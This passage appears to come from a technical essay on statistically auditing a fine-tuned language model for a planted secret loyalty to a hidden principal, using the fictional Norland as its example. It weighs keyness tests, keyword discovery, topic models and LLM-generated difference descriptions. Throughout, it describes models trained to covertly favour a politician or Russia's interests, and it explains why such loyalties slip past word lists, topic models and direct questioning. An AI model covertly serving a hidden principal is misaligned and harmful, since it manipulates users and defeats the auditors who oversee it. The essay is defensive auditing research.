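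If the tuned model mentions Norland in 24 responses and the base model in 6, all to different prompts, the flips are 24 to 6 and the p-value is about 0.001. Keeping the answers paired can lower the p-value. If four of the prompts asked about Norland's region and both models named Norland in response, those four would not count as flips. The count would then be 20 to 2, with a p-value of about 0.0001.

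The bootstrap also keeps the number of mentions. The auditor draws 1,000 prompts at random from the original 1,000, with repeats allowed, takes both models' answers to each, and computes the difference in mentions. After thousands of repetitions, the middle 95% of the differences form a confidence interval. Lijffijt and colleagues resampled their two groups of texts separately because the novels weren't paired, but an auditor should keep both models' answers to a prompt together. This matters even more if each model answered every prompt several times, since ten answers to the same question about Norland are not independent observations.

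| | Spread thinly | Concentrated |
|---|---|---|
| Mentions, tuned / base | 24 / 6 | 24 / 6 |
| Responses with the name, tuned / base | 24 / 6 | 3 / 3 |
| Dunning's $G^2$ | 11.6 | 11.6 |
| Sign test, p-value | 0.001 | 1 |
| Extra mentions by the tuned model, 95% interval | 7 to 29 | −6 to 50 |

The interval is so wide in the concentrated case because about one resample in twenty includes none of the tuned model's three responses.

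Resampling is slow when the vocabulary is large. The documentation for *Bootstrap Test*, the software that accompanies the study of the British National Corpus, gives the smallest possible p-value as $1/(1+N)$ for $N$ resamples and suggests 9,999 as a good choice. Passing the Bonferroni threshold for 20,000 words would take about 400,000 resamples. Alternatively, the auditor can use a permutation test, which swaps the labels "tuned" and "base" at random within each prompt and recomputes the score. Mildenberger (2023), in *Assessing keyness using permutation tests*, points out that permutation works with almost any keyness score, so an auditor could use it to compute a p-value for log-odds.

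Linguists also measure dispersion, or how evenly a word is spread through a corpus. One measure that Lijffijt and colleagues use starts from the deviation of proportions,

$$DP=\frac{1}{2}\sum_i |s_i-v_i|$$

where $s_i$ is text $i$'s share of all the words and $v_i$ is its share of the uses of the word in question. Zero means perfectly even, and values near one mean highly concentrated. It is not much use for a rare name in short responses. In the tuned sample, Norland scores 0.976 when spread over 24 responses and 0.997 when confined to three. The plain number of responses shows the contrast far better.

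Sönning also found that simply counting the texts that contain a word works well. He used 32 measures to rank 700 verbs by how typical they were of academic writing compared with fiction, then checked how many of 223 known academic verbs each measure placed in the top 223. The log-likelihood test placed 48% of them there. The Wilcoxon test and the difference in the share of texts containing the verb both placed 75%. This is encouraging because the study, like a test on model organisms, checked rankings against known answers. But the compiler of the list of known verbs had favoured widely spread words, and a hidden principal may be mentioned in very few responses.

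### Kilgarriff's objection

A more basic criticism is that significance tests check a hypothesis that is never true. Kilgarriff (2005), in *Language is never, ever, ever, random*, argues that because people choose words for a purpose, two rates are never exactly equal, and enough data will always show a difference. He compares this to asking whether shoppers who buy cat food are more or less likely to buy shoe polish. A thousand shopping trips would show nothing, but a billion would almost certainly show some correlation, perhaps because both sell better on Saturdays.

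He supported this by randomly dividing 820 long texts from the British National Corpus into two halves. For each word, he computed a measure of discrepancy that would average 0.5 if individual words had been shuffled. The measure averaged 18.76 for the ten most common words and was still 1.15 for the rarest group.

That experiment is better evidence that words clump than that all significance testing is faulty. Lijffijt and colleagues agree with Kilgarriff that words are not independent, but their text-level tests gave sound p-values for most words on similar random halves. *Against statistical significance testing in corpus linguistics* (Koplenig, 2019) questions a different assumption, that a corpus is a random sample from which linguists can generalise to a whole language. This assumption is safer for auditors, whose samples are random draws from the two models, although their results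 apply only to the kind of prompts they used.

Kilgarriff's argument about large samples still holds for an audit, because fine-tuning probably shifts the rate of almost every word a little and an auditor can generate as much text as the budget allows. If the tuned model used a common word 918 times per 200,000 words and the base model used it 900 times, the 2% difference would pass even the Bonferroni threshold at about 25 million words per model.

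Stefan Gries replied to Kilgarriff in 2005 that effect sizes and confidence intervals could deal with the problem. An effect size measures how large a difference is, rather than how certain. In *Help in Applying Appropriate Statistical Test and Its Interpretation*, a 2010 mailing-list message, Gries added that p-values corrected for multiple testing sometimes work exactly as intended. He was answering a correspondent who preferred a rule of thumb that counts a difference only if one rate is at least twice the other.

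That rule would keep Norland, at four to one, and "theodolite", whose ratio is infinite, but discard "however", at 1.3 to one. To avoid this, the auditor can rank words by the lower end of a confidence interval for the ratio. If the mentions of Norland are spread thinly across responses, its 95% interval runs from 1.6 to 9.8, while the interval for "however" runs from 1.2 to 1.5 and the interval for "theodolite" starts at about 0.9. Norland then ranks first, without any background text. If its mentions are concentrated in three responses, its interval starts at about 0.8 and it ranks last.

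Comparing 20,000 words requires wider intervals, and with 1,000 prompts "however" would again rank first. With 4,000 prompts, the corrected interval for a thinly spread Norland would start at 1.4 and the one for "however" at 1.2. A larger sample raises both words' log-odds scores but still leaves Norland below "however". Ranking by the lower end of the interval moves Norland up as the sample grows, because the lower end of each interval approaches the true ratio.

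### A few long answers or many brief mentions

A name that appears briefly in many responses will easily pass a response-level test, but this doesn't show that the model favours it. The tuned model may have learned to use Norland as its stock example of a small country. The next step is the controlled swap with a comparable state.

A name concentrated in a few responses will usually fail the test, and a narrow secret loyalty could produce this pattern. Very few of 1,000 general prompts would meet the activation condition in Lamerton and Roger's experiment, so an auditor who discards every name that fails would also discard the politician in that experiment. The auditor should list mentions per response beside the number of responses, because three responses with eight mentions each might be long arguments for Norland, while three with two mentions each might be passing references.

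The auditor can ask for more text, unlike a linguist with one novel about Matilda. Drawing 100 new answers from each model to each of the three prompts would show whether the long passages about Norland recur and whether only the tuned model writes them. Those 600 answers would still reflect only three prompts. If the prompts share a feature, such as an angry user, the auditor can write 100 new prompts that also have it and run the sign test on the answers.

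## Keyword discovery: finding the words a searcher would not think of

Every score so far counts one word or phrase at a time, but a model can write about Norland without naming it. It can discuss the capital, Halvik (also fictional), praise the president, or repeat a slogan of the ruling party. Once log-odds or another score identifies Norland as a candidate, an auditor who counts only the name will miss these references. To catch them, the auditor has to count other words too, and people are surprisingly bad at thinking of those words.

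King, Lam and Roberts (2017), in *Computer-Assisted Keyword and Document Set Discovery from Unstructured Text*, asked 43 people, mostly political science undergraduates, for keywords that would pick out the posts about Obamacare, the US health insurance reform, from 10,000 Twitter posts containing the word "healthcare". The participants were given a description of the posts and could look at a sample. The median list had eight words. The participants produced 149 different words, but 66% of these appeared on only one person's list. When the exercise was repeated with the 2013 Boston Marathon bombings, the median list had seven words, and 59% of the different words appeared on only one person's list.

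The participants must have known most of the words they left out, since nearly every word on the combined lists is recognisably about its subject. King and colleagues point to a well-studied effect in which seeing one item from a set helps people remember others, but seeing more than a few makes the rest harder to recall.

An incomplete keyword list can also distort the conclusion. King and colleagues measured the average sentiment of the posts that each participant's list would retrieve about the bombings. Some averages were very negative and others positive, because people used different words to describe the attack than to express solidarity afterwards. Similarly, an auditor who searches only for "Norland" might collect neutral reporting and miss the praise.

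### The algorithm

People recognise a relevant word far more reliably than they recall one. King and colleagues therefore have software propose the words and a person choose among them:

1. The researcher collects a reference set of documents that are almost certainly about the subject, and a search set that probably contains more of them among many others. No document belongs to both.
2. Software trains several classifiers, which are programs that learn to sort documents into categories, to tell the reference set from the search set.
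3. The classifiers estimate how likely each search-set document is to have come from the reference set. None of them did, so a high estimate is a mistake, but it shows that the document resembles the reference set. The documents that at least one classifier misplaces form the target set.
4. Software lists the words in the search set, usually leaving out the rarest. It assigns each word to the target set or to the remaining documents, depending on which has the larger share of documents containing it, and ranks the words in each list.
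5. The researcher reads both lists, picks useful words, adds them to the search and runs the procedure again.

A vote from any one of the classifiers is enough here, instead of the usual average or majority vote, because one classifier may detect an aspect of the subject that the others miss.

For the ranking, let $a$ and $b$ be the numbers of documents that contain the word in the target set and in the rest of the search set, and let $c$ and $d$ be the numbers that do not. With the settings that King and colleagues used, the score is proportional to

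$$\frac{a!\,b!}{(a+b+1)!}\times\frac{c!\,d!}{(c+d+1)!}$$

The left-hand fraction is largest when all the documents containing the word fall on one side, and the right-hand fraction is largest when all the documents without it fall on one side. A word scores well if knowing whether a document contains it makes it easy to guess which side the document is on.

### Bombings in Boston and a scandal in Chongqing

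For a test with known answers, King and colleagues built a search set from posts containing "boston". The target posts were from 15 to 18 April 2013 and also had the hashtag #bostonbombings. The others were from 12 and 13 April, before the attack, so they could not be about it. The reference set was 5,909 posts with the hashtag but without "boston". The researchers deleted both terms from all the text so that the classifiers could not use them.

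They ran the procedure once, with two simple classifiers and no human choices. The top 25 words for the target included "prayforboston", "fbi", "arrest" and "victim", while the other list was mostly sports terms, such as "celtic", "bruin" and "sox". As search terms, the algorithm's top 145 words found relevant posts about as well as the 145 words the participants had produced between them, and returned far fewer irrelevant posts.

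One error is worrying for an auditor because it involves a name. "Tsarnaev", the surname of the two bombers, appeared in the list of words unrelated to the attack. Anyone who had followed the news would have spotted the mistake, but only if they read that list too.

In another application, writers were hiding names on purpose. In February 2012 Wang Lijun, the police chief of Chongqing, went to a US consulate, and the scandal that followed brought down the city's party leader, Bo Xilai. Chinese social media sites filtered out posts with the two men's names, so users invented substitutes. King and colleagues took posts containing "bxl", the initials of Bo's name, as their reference set and posts containing the phrase "Chongqing incident" as their search set. The top 100 words included a homophone of Wang Lijun's name. When they used that homophone to define a new reference set, they found "matron",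 a nickname for Wang. Another round produced "hwd", which stood for Neil Heywood, a British businessman whose murder was part of the scandal.

Each discovery needed a person who knew the story. Many of the listed words were ordinary vocabulary about the scandal, and someone had to recognize "hwd" as a disguised name and work out whose it was. *Resolving Entity Morphs in Censored Data* (Huang, Wen and colleagues, 2013) treats this decoding as a separate research problem, with examples such as "Peace West King", which also meant Bo Xilai.

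### Expanding a candidate name

An auditor who already suspects Norland can use the method almost as intended. The reference set is the 24 tuned responses that mention Norland, and the search set is the other 976. The auditor should first delete the word "Norland" from the text. It appears in every reference response and no search response, so the classifiers would otherwise learn only that word.

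Suppose the classifiers place 40 of the 976 responses in the target set. The capital, "Halvik", appears in 10 of those 40 and in 2 of the other 936, while the style word "however" appears in 30 and 650. The natural logarithms of their scores are about −145 and −174, so "Halvik" ranks far above "however". "However" was hard to remove when comparing the two models, but it ranks low here because the tuned model wrote both sets and uses the word at a similar rate in each.

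The list might also include the president's title, a party slogan and the names of allied states. Some of these terms could change the auditor's mind about who the principal is. For example, if one minister or state-owned company keeps appearing beside Norland, the model may be loyal to that minister or company rather than to the country.

The small number of responses is a serious limitation. In the Boston test, about 30% of the search set was on topic. King and colleagues also tried shares from 1% to 40%, and when the share was very small, the words got worse quickly after the first few. If only a dozen of the 976 responses allude to Norland, the share is about 1%, and the auditor should trust only the top of the list. Asking both models more questions about Norland's region would help.

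Automatically adding the most similar words to a short keyword list usually made the results worse when Wankmüller (2022), in *A Comparison of Approaches for Imbalanced Classification Problems*, tested it on German tweets about refugees, social media posts insulting disabled people and news articles about crude oil. Active learning, in which a person labels documents that the software selects, did much better. With 1,000 labelled documents, it beat keyword lists by 0.19 to 0.48 on a scale from 0 to 1 that combines completeness and accuracy. But that is a lot of labelling for one candidate, and Wankmüller suggests that keywords may do about as well when the subject is a person or organisation with only a few usual names, as many principals would be. A language model could also propose aliases, although according to *InfiniSearch* (2026) it will often produce many unspecific keywords unless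 the prompt limits their number.

A longer list of words can strengthen the evidence. Suppose that counting mentions of Halvik and the president as well raises the number of prompts on which only the tuned model refers to Norland from 24 to 40, and the number on which only the base model does from 6 to 12. The p-value of the sign test then falls from about 0.001 to 0.0001. But this comparison is unfair if the aliases came from the tuned model's responses, because the auditor has then picked words that model happened to use. The base model might write "the Halvik authorities" where the tuned model writes "the Halvik leadership", and only the second phrase would be on the list. The auditor should therefore look for aliases in both models' responses and count them in answers to held-out prompts.

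*Where Language-Model Vocabulary Rose on Stack Exchange* (Liu, 2026) tracked 56 words that language models are known to overuse through 3.8 million answers on 170 question-and-answer sites. From the second quarter of 2023, the share of answers containing them was about 14% above its earlier trend. For comparison, Liu drew 1,000 lists of ordinary words with matching frequencies, and the largest rise among them was about 7%. An auditor could also check the Norland list this way, by comparing it with lists of the capitals, leaders and slogans of similar countries. If those rose too, the tuned model may simply be writing more about foreign affairs in general.

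### Searching without a candidate

An auditor with no name to start from could use all the tuned responses as the reference set and all the base responses as the search set. The software would run, but its lists would probably not be very useful.

One fault is that the algorithm takes its keywords only from the search set, here the base model's responses, so it cannot list a name that the base model did not mention. This is easily fixed by swapping the two sets, so that the base responses become the reference set and the tuned responses become the search set. The auditor then takes the tuned responses that no classifier mistakes for the base model's and reads the words typical of them.

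The harder problem is that the label "tuned" covers everything the training changed. A classifier learns whatever helps it sort the responses, and the name Norland hardly helps. A classifier that labeled every response containing the name "tuned" and labeled the rest at random would get 1,009 of the 2,000 responses right on average, nine more than chance. If the tuned model used bullet points in 60% of its responses and the base model in 40%, a classifier based only on bullet points would get 1,200 right.

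In *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025) trained a classifier that could tell text by the base version of Qwen2.5-7B from text by its instruction-tuned version with 96.8% accuracy. They also trained a simple classifier on words and word pairs from five chat models and looked at which terms it relied on most. For ChatGPT, these included "certainly", "overall" and "such as". When they replaced all the text with a placeholder and kept only the formatting, a classifier still identified the right model 73.1% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.

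The style is also hard to remove. When Sun and colleagues asked four instruction-tuned models for a single short paragraph, the classifier's accuracy fell only from 96.3% to 93.0%. Asking for plain text without formatting lowered it to 91.4%. Even after another language model paraphrased every response, accuracy was 92.2%.

A checkpoint and its fine-tuned version should be more alike than these models, which came from different companies, but fine-tuning alone can introduce a new style. Sun and colleagues trained one copy of the raw Qwen model on responses written by a Llama model and another on responses written by a Gemma model, and a classifier told the two copies apart with 98.9% accuracy. If someone planted a loyalty using text from another language model, that model's characteristic phrases could easily rank above Norland.

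In addition to using a fixed list, Liu selected words from the data by taking the 100 that had risen furthest above their trends on half of the sites. Liu wanted to find the vocabulary of language models, but the lists mostly reflected which subjects had become more popular. One began with "configuration", "overall", "skills" and "children", and the other had "oxygen" and "egypt" among its first 20 words. An auditor might well have mistaken "egypt" for a principal. An audit that gives both models the same prompts would be less affected by such differences in subject.

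The human step also works less well without a candidate. King and colleagues define the reference set as examples of a single concept, and their users choose words that fit it. Users can change the concept along the way, which helps someone exploring a new subject. But tuned responses have only the model that wrote them in common, so an auditor has only prior suspicions to guide the choice of words. Repetition makes this worse, because someone who suspects Russia will pick "Moscow", and the next round will supply more words about Russia. Keyword-assisted topic models need a concept in advance for much the same reason.

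Auditors who question a model directly also depend on knowing the principal. Lamerton and Roger used five techniques with prewritten prompts, and none exposed the planted loyalty until the auditor knew the politician's name. Even then, the best result was 17%.

### A principal the model never names

A model can serve its principal without mentioning it. For example, Sheshadri and colleagues trained models to subtly favor Russia's geopolitical interests in policy discussions. Such a model could argue against a new military base without using the word "Russia".

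Word lists can still pick up some of this, because people on different sides of a dispute often use different terms. King and colleagues note that supporters of "gay marriage" came to call it "marriage equality", and that American conservatives relabelled "late-term abortion" as "partial-birth abortion". If the base model writes about the "annexation" of a province and the tuned model about its "reunification", both words will stand out in a comparison of the two samples. An auditor can then look up which country took the province and consider it as a candidate for the principal.

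Harsher treatment of a rival also changes the model's word choice. Suppose Norland's rival is Sudmark. The auditor can collect the sentences in which each model mentions Sudmark and compare the words around the name. If "corrupt" and "aggressor" are more common in the tuned model's sentences, the auditor should then check sentences about other countries to see whether the model has become harsher about everyone. If the change is specific to Sudmark, the auditor knows which country the loyalty harms but not which country it serves, since several might benefit.

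Pronouns are harder to use. King and colleagues followed the usual practice of removing common function words and all words shorter than three letters from the Boston posts, which deletes "he", "she" and "it". Software that links pronouns to names can recover some of these references if the name appears in the prompt or the response. Descriptions such as "the northern republic" can be counted as phrases, but every count will be small if the model words the description differently each time.

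Coded names like those on Chinese social media seem less likely. They worked because readers knew the scandal and could guess who was meant. To win users over to Norland's side, a model has to be understood by people who don't know the code, so arguing for policies that suit Norland would work better.

Word lists fail on those arguments. "The tariffs on steel should stay" and "the tariffs on steel should go" differ by one common word, and a list that ranks "tariffs" highly doesn't show which side the model took. Omissions are nearly as hard to see. If the tuned model stops mentioning corruption in Norland, the only sign is that "corruption" becomes slightly more typical of the base model, so the auditor should also read the list of words the tuned model uses less.

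## Topic models: why a rare name seldom gets a topic

A topic model groups words that tend to appear in the same documents. The auditor doesn't supply any keywords, and the software can group "Norland", "Halvik" and the name of the ruling party together even if no single response contains all three. This could help an auditor who has no candidate and worries about aliases, but a group usually needs far more text than 30 mentions of a name provide.

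### From a story about writing to a table of topics

The standard method is latent Dirichlet allocation, or LDA, which Blei, Ng and Jordan (2003), in *Latent Dirichlet Allocation*, based on an imaginary account of how people write. The account assumes a fixed number of topics, each of which gives a probability to every word in the vocabulary. A politics topic, for instance, gives high probabilities to "government" and "minister". The writer then produces each document as follows:

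1. Draw a mixture of topics for the document, such as 60% politics and 40% economics. The Dirichlet distribution, which gives the method its name, supplies these mixtures.
2. For each word position, draw one topic according to the mixture.
3. Draw a word from that topic.

LDA works backwards from this account of writing, although nobody writes this way. The account also ignores word order, so LDA can't distinguish an argument for steel tariffs from an argument against them. Given only the finished documents, the software searches for topics and mixtures that would make their words probable. It returns one table with the probability of every word in each topic, and another with each topic's share of every document. An analyst usually reads the ten or twenty most probable words in a topic and makes up a label such as "politics".

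One common way to fit the model is Gibbs sampling. The software assigns every word to a random topic, then goes through the text many times, reassigning one word at a time. Kim, Chung and Oh (2012), in *Variable Selection for Latent Dirichlet Allocation*, give a general form of the rule. In ordinary LDA, the probability of moving word $w$ in document $d$ to topic $k$ is

$$P(k)\propto (n_{dk}+\alpha)\,\frac{n_{kw}+\beta}{n_k+\beta V}$$

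Here $n_{dk}$ is the number of other words in the document that belong to the topic, $n_{kw}$ is the number of other occurrences of the same word that belong to the topic, $n_k$ is the total number of words in the topic, and $V$ is the size of the vocabulary. The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are small and keep the probabilities above zero. A word therefore tends to join a topic that is already common in its document and contains other occurrences of that word.

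At the random start, the 30 mentions of Norland are scattered over all the topics, so the fraction on the right hardly favours any topic, and the first factor decides the assignment. If a response has 120 words in the politics topic and two in some other topic, its mention of Norland will almost certainly be assigned to politics. After a few passes, politics contains most of the mentions, and the fraction on the right then keeps them there.

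### Adding the labels "base" and "tuned"

An auditor could fit LDA to all 2,000 responses and then compare each topic's average share in the two samples. Roberts, Stewart and colleagues built this comparison into the model in *Structural Topic Models for Open-Ended Survey Responses*. In their simulations, the two-stage approach with LDA gave noisier estimates.

Their structural topic model uses document labels in two ways. A label can change a topic's prevalence, meaning how much of a document the topic takes up, through an ordinary regression. It can also change the wording within a topic. *Citizens at the forefront of the constitutional debate* (2020), which applies the model to public participation in Chile, lists the parts of the wording formula. For word $w$, topic $k$ and label $g$, they combine as

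$$P(w\mid k,g)\propto \exp\left(m_w+\kappa_{k,w}+\kappa_{g,w}+\kappa_{k,g,w}\right)$$

where $m_w$ is the word's background frequency on a logarithmic scale. The other terms are adjustments for the topic, for the label, and for the particular combination of the two. In an audit, the combined term would capture a habit such as the tuned model using "Norland" more than the base model when both write about politics.

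Roberts and colleagues tested the method on a survey experiment about immigration. The experimenters encouraged some respondents to worry about immigration and asked the others just to think about it. Everyone then wrote an answer in their own words. The structural topic model used each respondent's experimental group and party as labels and divided the answers into three topics. One topic, with words such as "job", "tax", "welfare" and "crime", had a share 0.28 higher in the answers of the group encouraged to worry than in those of the other group, with a 90% interval from 0.23 to 0.33. Human coders who read the same answers also found an effect.

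Roberts and colleagues also shuffled the group labels at random and refitted the topic model, and no false effects appeared. An auditor can run the same check as a permutation test, randomly swapping the "base" and "tuned" labels within each prompt.

### The size of a topic

The same researchers analysed what 2,323 Americans named as the country's most important problem after the 2008 election. Human coders had assigned one answer to the category "China". The structural topic model had 60 topics, but none was about China, because too few people had mentioned it. It did have a topic for Barack Obama, whom many respondents named, although the coders had no category for him. So a topic model can find a name nobody listed in advance if enough people mention it.

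Norland is closer to China than to Obama. Its 30 mentions are 0.0075% of the 400,000 words in the two samples. With 50 topics of equal size, each would have 8,000 words. If all 30 mentions were assigned to a politics topic, Norland would make up 0.375% of it. In most text, the second most common word is about half as frequent as the first, the third about a third as frequent, and so on. If the topic followed that pattern, Norland would rank about thirtieth, and an analyst who read only the top twenty words would miss it.

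Giving Norland its own topic would hardly improve the fit. The usual measure of fit adds up the logarithms of the probabilities that the model gives to the words in the text. In a response entirely about politics, the politics topic gives "Norland" a probability of 0.375% at each position. No topic could do better than 100% at exactly the right positions, which is 267 times higher. The largest possible gain from the name is therefore

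$$30\times\ln 267\approx 168$$

But the number of topics is fixed, so the software would have to merge two others to give Norland its own. The merger would affect about 16,000 words, and an average fall of just over 1% in their probabilities would cancel the whole gain. If the merged topics had no words in common, the probabilities would halve and the log-likelihood would fall by about 11,000. The best fit therefore keeps Norland in the politics topic.

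This calculation counts only the name. If the models also wrote long passages about Norland's harbours, its president and its quarrel with Sudmark, a separate topic would make those words more probable too. Whether Norland gets a topic therefore depends on how much of the text is about it, and a few hundred words are rarely enough.

Comparing topic prevalence doesn't reveal the name either. The tuned model's 18 extra mentions raise the politics topic's share of its text by 0.009 percentage points, compared with 28 points in the immigration experiment. Comparing the wording within each topic is more promising, because the politics topic keeps all the mentions of Norland but only about a fiftieth of the uses of "however". This works like grouping the prompts by subject, except that the software forms the groups. But 50 topics and 20,000 words allow a million such comparisons, and the structural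 topic model shrinks the estimated differences in wording towards zero to avoid finding patterns in noise. *How to Make Causal Inferences Using Texts* (2018) lets the experimental group affect only prevalence, and an auditor who copied that choice would lose the part of the model most likely to reveal Norland.

### Variants that might help

Eisenstein, Ahmed and Xing (2011), in *Sparse Additive Generative Models of Text*, object that LDA has to learn the frequency of "the" and "of" again for every topic. Their model, SAGE, starts from one set of background word frequencies and describes each topic or label only by its deviations from them, most of which it sets to exactly zero. In sorting newsgroup posts by subject, SAGE beat the standard approach at every amount of training data tested, by more than ten percentage points when data were scarce.

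For the label "tuned", SAGE would give an auditor a short list of words with their deviations, but it allows rare words very little variation, so "however" would probably get onto the list before Norland. With a Laplace prior of fixed strength, a word's deviation is nonzero only if its count differs from the expected count by more than a set threshold. The tuned model used Norland 24 times, when 15 would be expected from the combined samples, so the excess is 9, compared with 150 for "however". A threshold low enough to include Norland would also include every style word with an excess above 9.

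Contrastive topic models are used to find structure that is present in one collection of texts and absent from another. One approach counts how often each pair of words appears together in the tuned responses, subtracts a multiple of the count in the base responses, and fits topics to what remains. Suppose "Norland" and "aid" appear together in 16 tuned responses and 4 base responses, while the style words "however" and "overall" appear together in 300 and 225. Plain subtraction leaves 12 and 75, so the style pair still dominates. Subtracting one and a half times the base count leaves 10 for the Norland pair and a negative number for the style pair. The auditor can therefore use the multiplier to remove habits that fine-tuning strengthened only a little, but should choose it beforehand, as with the strength of the prior in log-odds. A topic still needs several words that occur together, which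 a few passing mentions may not provide.

BERTopic turns each document into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then finds dense clusters of embeddings, and only then lists the words typical of each cluster (Prouteau, Lareau and colleagues, 2026, *When Numbers Tell Half the Story*). A name that is rare overall can top such a list, but the cluster has to exist first. Because an embedding represents the whole response, a 200-word answer about shipping that mentions Norland once will sit among other answers about shipping. Since both models answered the same prompts, most clusters will reflect the prompts and contain about as many responses from one model as from the other. The auditor should look for clusters that contain many more tuned responses than base ones. *A Comparative Evaluation of Structural Topic Models and BERTopic* (2026) recommends the structural topic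 model for estimating how labels affect topics, because that model uses the labels during the fit.

Keyword-assisted topic models, which the software package keyATM implements, can find a small topic. The researcher gives some of the topics a short list of keywords. The model draws some of the words in such a topic from the keyword list alone and the rest from the topic's full vocabulary. This ties the topic to its keywords, and other words that occur near them can then join it. An auditor who already suspected Norland could supply "Norland" and "Halvik" and learn what else the tuned model says about the country. An auditor with no suspect would have to supply the names of every plausible principal, which amounts to testing a list of candidates.

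### How far to trust the topics

Any fitted topic model returns a full set of topics, whether or not they mean anything. In *Reading Tea Leaves*, Chang, Boyd-Graber and colleagues devised a test of whether people can make sense of them. They showed participants a topic's five most probable words, mixed with one word from elsewhere, and asked which word didn't belong. The added word is easy to spot if the topic is coherent. The researchers fitted three kinds of topic model to newspaper and encyclopedia articles, with 50, 100 and 150 topics. The kind that generally predicted unseen text best did worst in this test, so an auditor can't rely on statistical fit to choose a readable model.

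Their preparation of the text matters even more for an audit. They deleted all proper nouns before fitting, because early versions of the test had required too much encyclopedic knowledge. That was sensible for an experiment on human judgement, but in an audit it would remove every principal's name. A minimum count can also remove a name. Prouteau and colleagues dropped words that appeared in fewer than 50 sentences of a 65-million-word collection, and the same rule would delete Norland from the auditor's much smaller samples.

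Because human tests are expensive, researchers mostly use automatic coherence scores, which are high when a topic's top words often occur together in some reference text. Of the 40 papers Hoyle, Goel and colleagues (2021) examined in *Is Automated Topic Model Evaluation Broken?*, all claimed better coherence for new topic models, but none had systematically tested this on people. When Hoyle, Goel and colleagues ran human tests, about a fifth of the differences that were significant by even the best automatic scores did not appear in human judgements. In Prouteau and colleagues' tests on articles about the philosophy of science, the model with the highest coherence scores had the lowest accuracy in the intruder test, at 69%, while BERTopic reached 90% with the second-lowest coherence scores.

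The topics also depend on the random starting point. *ChatGPT vs Teachers vs Students* (2026), a study of Reddit discussions, refitted LDA from five other starting points. The word lists of matching topics overlapped by about 0.34, where two ten-word lists that share five words score 0.33. *TriTopic* (2026) reports agreement of about 0.72 between runs of standard software, where 1 is perfect, though the paper promotes a rival method. Some collections give more stable results. *Exploring Topic Trends in COVID-19 Research Literature using Non-Negative Matrix Factorization* (2025) found stable topics even with more than 25 of them, using a method related to the matrix factorisation that Kocher and colleagues apply to next-token scores.

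Refitting the model and keeping only the topics that recur is a limited precaution, because a misleading topic could recur too. In *Repeatability is not recovery*, Magsarjav, Mitchell and colleagues (2025) generated artificial collections from ten known topics, so that they could check the fitted topics against the true ones. Each collection had 1,000 documents of 100 to 300 words, about the size of one of the auditor's samples. They fitted LDA 50 times to each of 50 collections. The fitted topics generally resembled one another more than they resembled the true ones, although LDA did recover the top words when the true topics had no vocabulary in common.

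The usual check on repeated runs compares only the topics' most probable words, so it can also miss differences in how much of each response a topic takes up, which an audit depends on. Schroeder and Wood-Doughty (2024), in *Reliability of Topic Modeling*, fitted a simple two-topic model ten times. The usual check gave a perfect score, even though nine runs placed sample documents almost entirely in one topic or the other and one run split them about half and half.

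The number of topics affects Norland more than any other setting. When the COVID-19 study went from 20 topics to 40, separate topics appeared for sleep problems, stroke and stem cells. Prouteau and colleagues likewise suggest that a search for narrow themes may need more topics. But on the artificial collections with overlapping topics, coherence scores generally favoured fewer than the true ten. An auditor who used such a score to choose the number could end up with broader topics, in which Norland would be even less prominent. Using 500 topics, however, would mean reading 500 word lists, and with about 800 words of text per topic, many of the topics would probably be noise.

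### Loyalties that change the subject

Topic models should do much better with a loyalty that changes the subject of many responses. Suppose the tuned model tends to bring up foreign investment when asked about jobs, energy or transport, because Norland's government wants to buy ports and power stations abroad. If it adds 60 words about foreign investment to 200 of its 1,000 responses, those 12,000 words are 6% of its text, which is more than enough for a topic. If the base model almost never raises the subject, the structural topic model should estimate an effect of about six percentage points, with a 95% interval of roughly five to seven.

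A word list might show the same change as "investors", "port", "grid" and "stake", scattered among hundreds of style words. The topic model would group these words and identify the responses that use them most, which the auditor could read. This would work even if the tuned model never named Norland, but the auditor would still have to work out who benefits from more foreign investment. Ordinary fine-tuning also changes which subjects a model writes about, so a company that trained its assistant on business news could produce the same topic without favouring anybody.

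When the activation condition is narrow, the relevant text is again too small a part of the whole. As with log-odds, the auditor can analyze one group of prompts at a time. The answers to the 100 prompts on foreign policy contain 40,000 words, so 50 topics would have about 800 words each. If one topic held all 30 mentions of Norland, the name would make up 3.75% of its words and would probably be among its top five. Doing this for all ten groups again means reading 500 word lists. The small topics would also be less stable, so Norland might be near the top of a list in one run and gone in the next.

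## Descriptions written by language models: two experiments of 2026

A word list or a topic can show that the tuned model writes more about steel tariffs, but not which side it takes. A language model that has read both sets of responses can state both in a sentence such as "the tuned model argues for keeping steel tariffs." In *Describing Differences between Text Distributions with Natural Language*, Zhong, Snell and colleagues (2022) had GPT-3 compare five texts from each of two collections and propose descriptions of the difference, which another model then checked on 400 pairs of texts. In *Goal Driven Discovery of Distributional Differences via Language Descriptions*, Zhong, Zhang and colleagues (2023) also told the proposing model what the user wanted to learn. In *VibeCheck*, Dunlap, Mandal and colleagues (2024) looked for traits, such as friendliness, that distinguish one language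 model's answers from another's.

The checking matters because language models readily propose differences that aren't there. In the 2022 tests, a smaller version of GPT-3 came close to the human description in 7% of 54 tasks by itself, and in 61% with fine-tuning and checking.

Two experiments in 2026 tested this approach on models with known changes. One used fine-tuned models with a planted behaviour, and the other used a model with hidden instructions to play a character.

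### From paired responses to sentences

Kempf and colleagues gave the base and tuned models the same 1,000 prompts from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots, and compared two ways of turning the responses into descriptions. One uses language models throughout:

1. For each prompt, Gemini 2.5 Flash reads both responses and lists how they differ, for example "Model A is more verbose".
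2. Software replaces the models' names with a placeholder, so that "Model A is more verbose" and "Model B is more verbose" count as the same kind of difference. It then turns each statement into an embedding and groups the embeddings that lie close together.
3. Gemini summarises each group in one testable sentence.
4. The software restores the names and counts how many statements in the group refer to each model. The majority sets the direction of the description. If the majority is below 65%, the software discards the group.

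In the invented audit, Norland appears in 24 of the tuned model's responses and 6 of the base model's, so about 80% of the statements about it would point to the tuned model, and the group would pass the last step. The name is more likely to be lost at an earlier step. Gemini may not list a passing mention as a difference. If it does, the software may group "uses Norland as an example" with other statements about examples, and the summary could read "gives more concrete examples".

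The other method uses a sparse autoencoder. When a language model reads a token, each of its layers represents the token as a long list of numbers, and a single number usually plays a part in many unrelated concepts. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that converts this list, $x$, into a much longer list, $a$, and then back into an approximation of the original:

$$a=\sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\,x+b_{\text{enc}}),\qquad \hat{x}=W_{\text{dec}}\,a+b_{\text{dec}}$$

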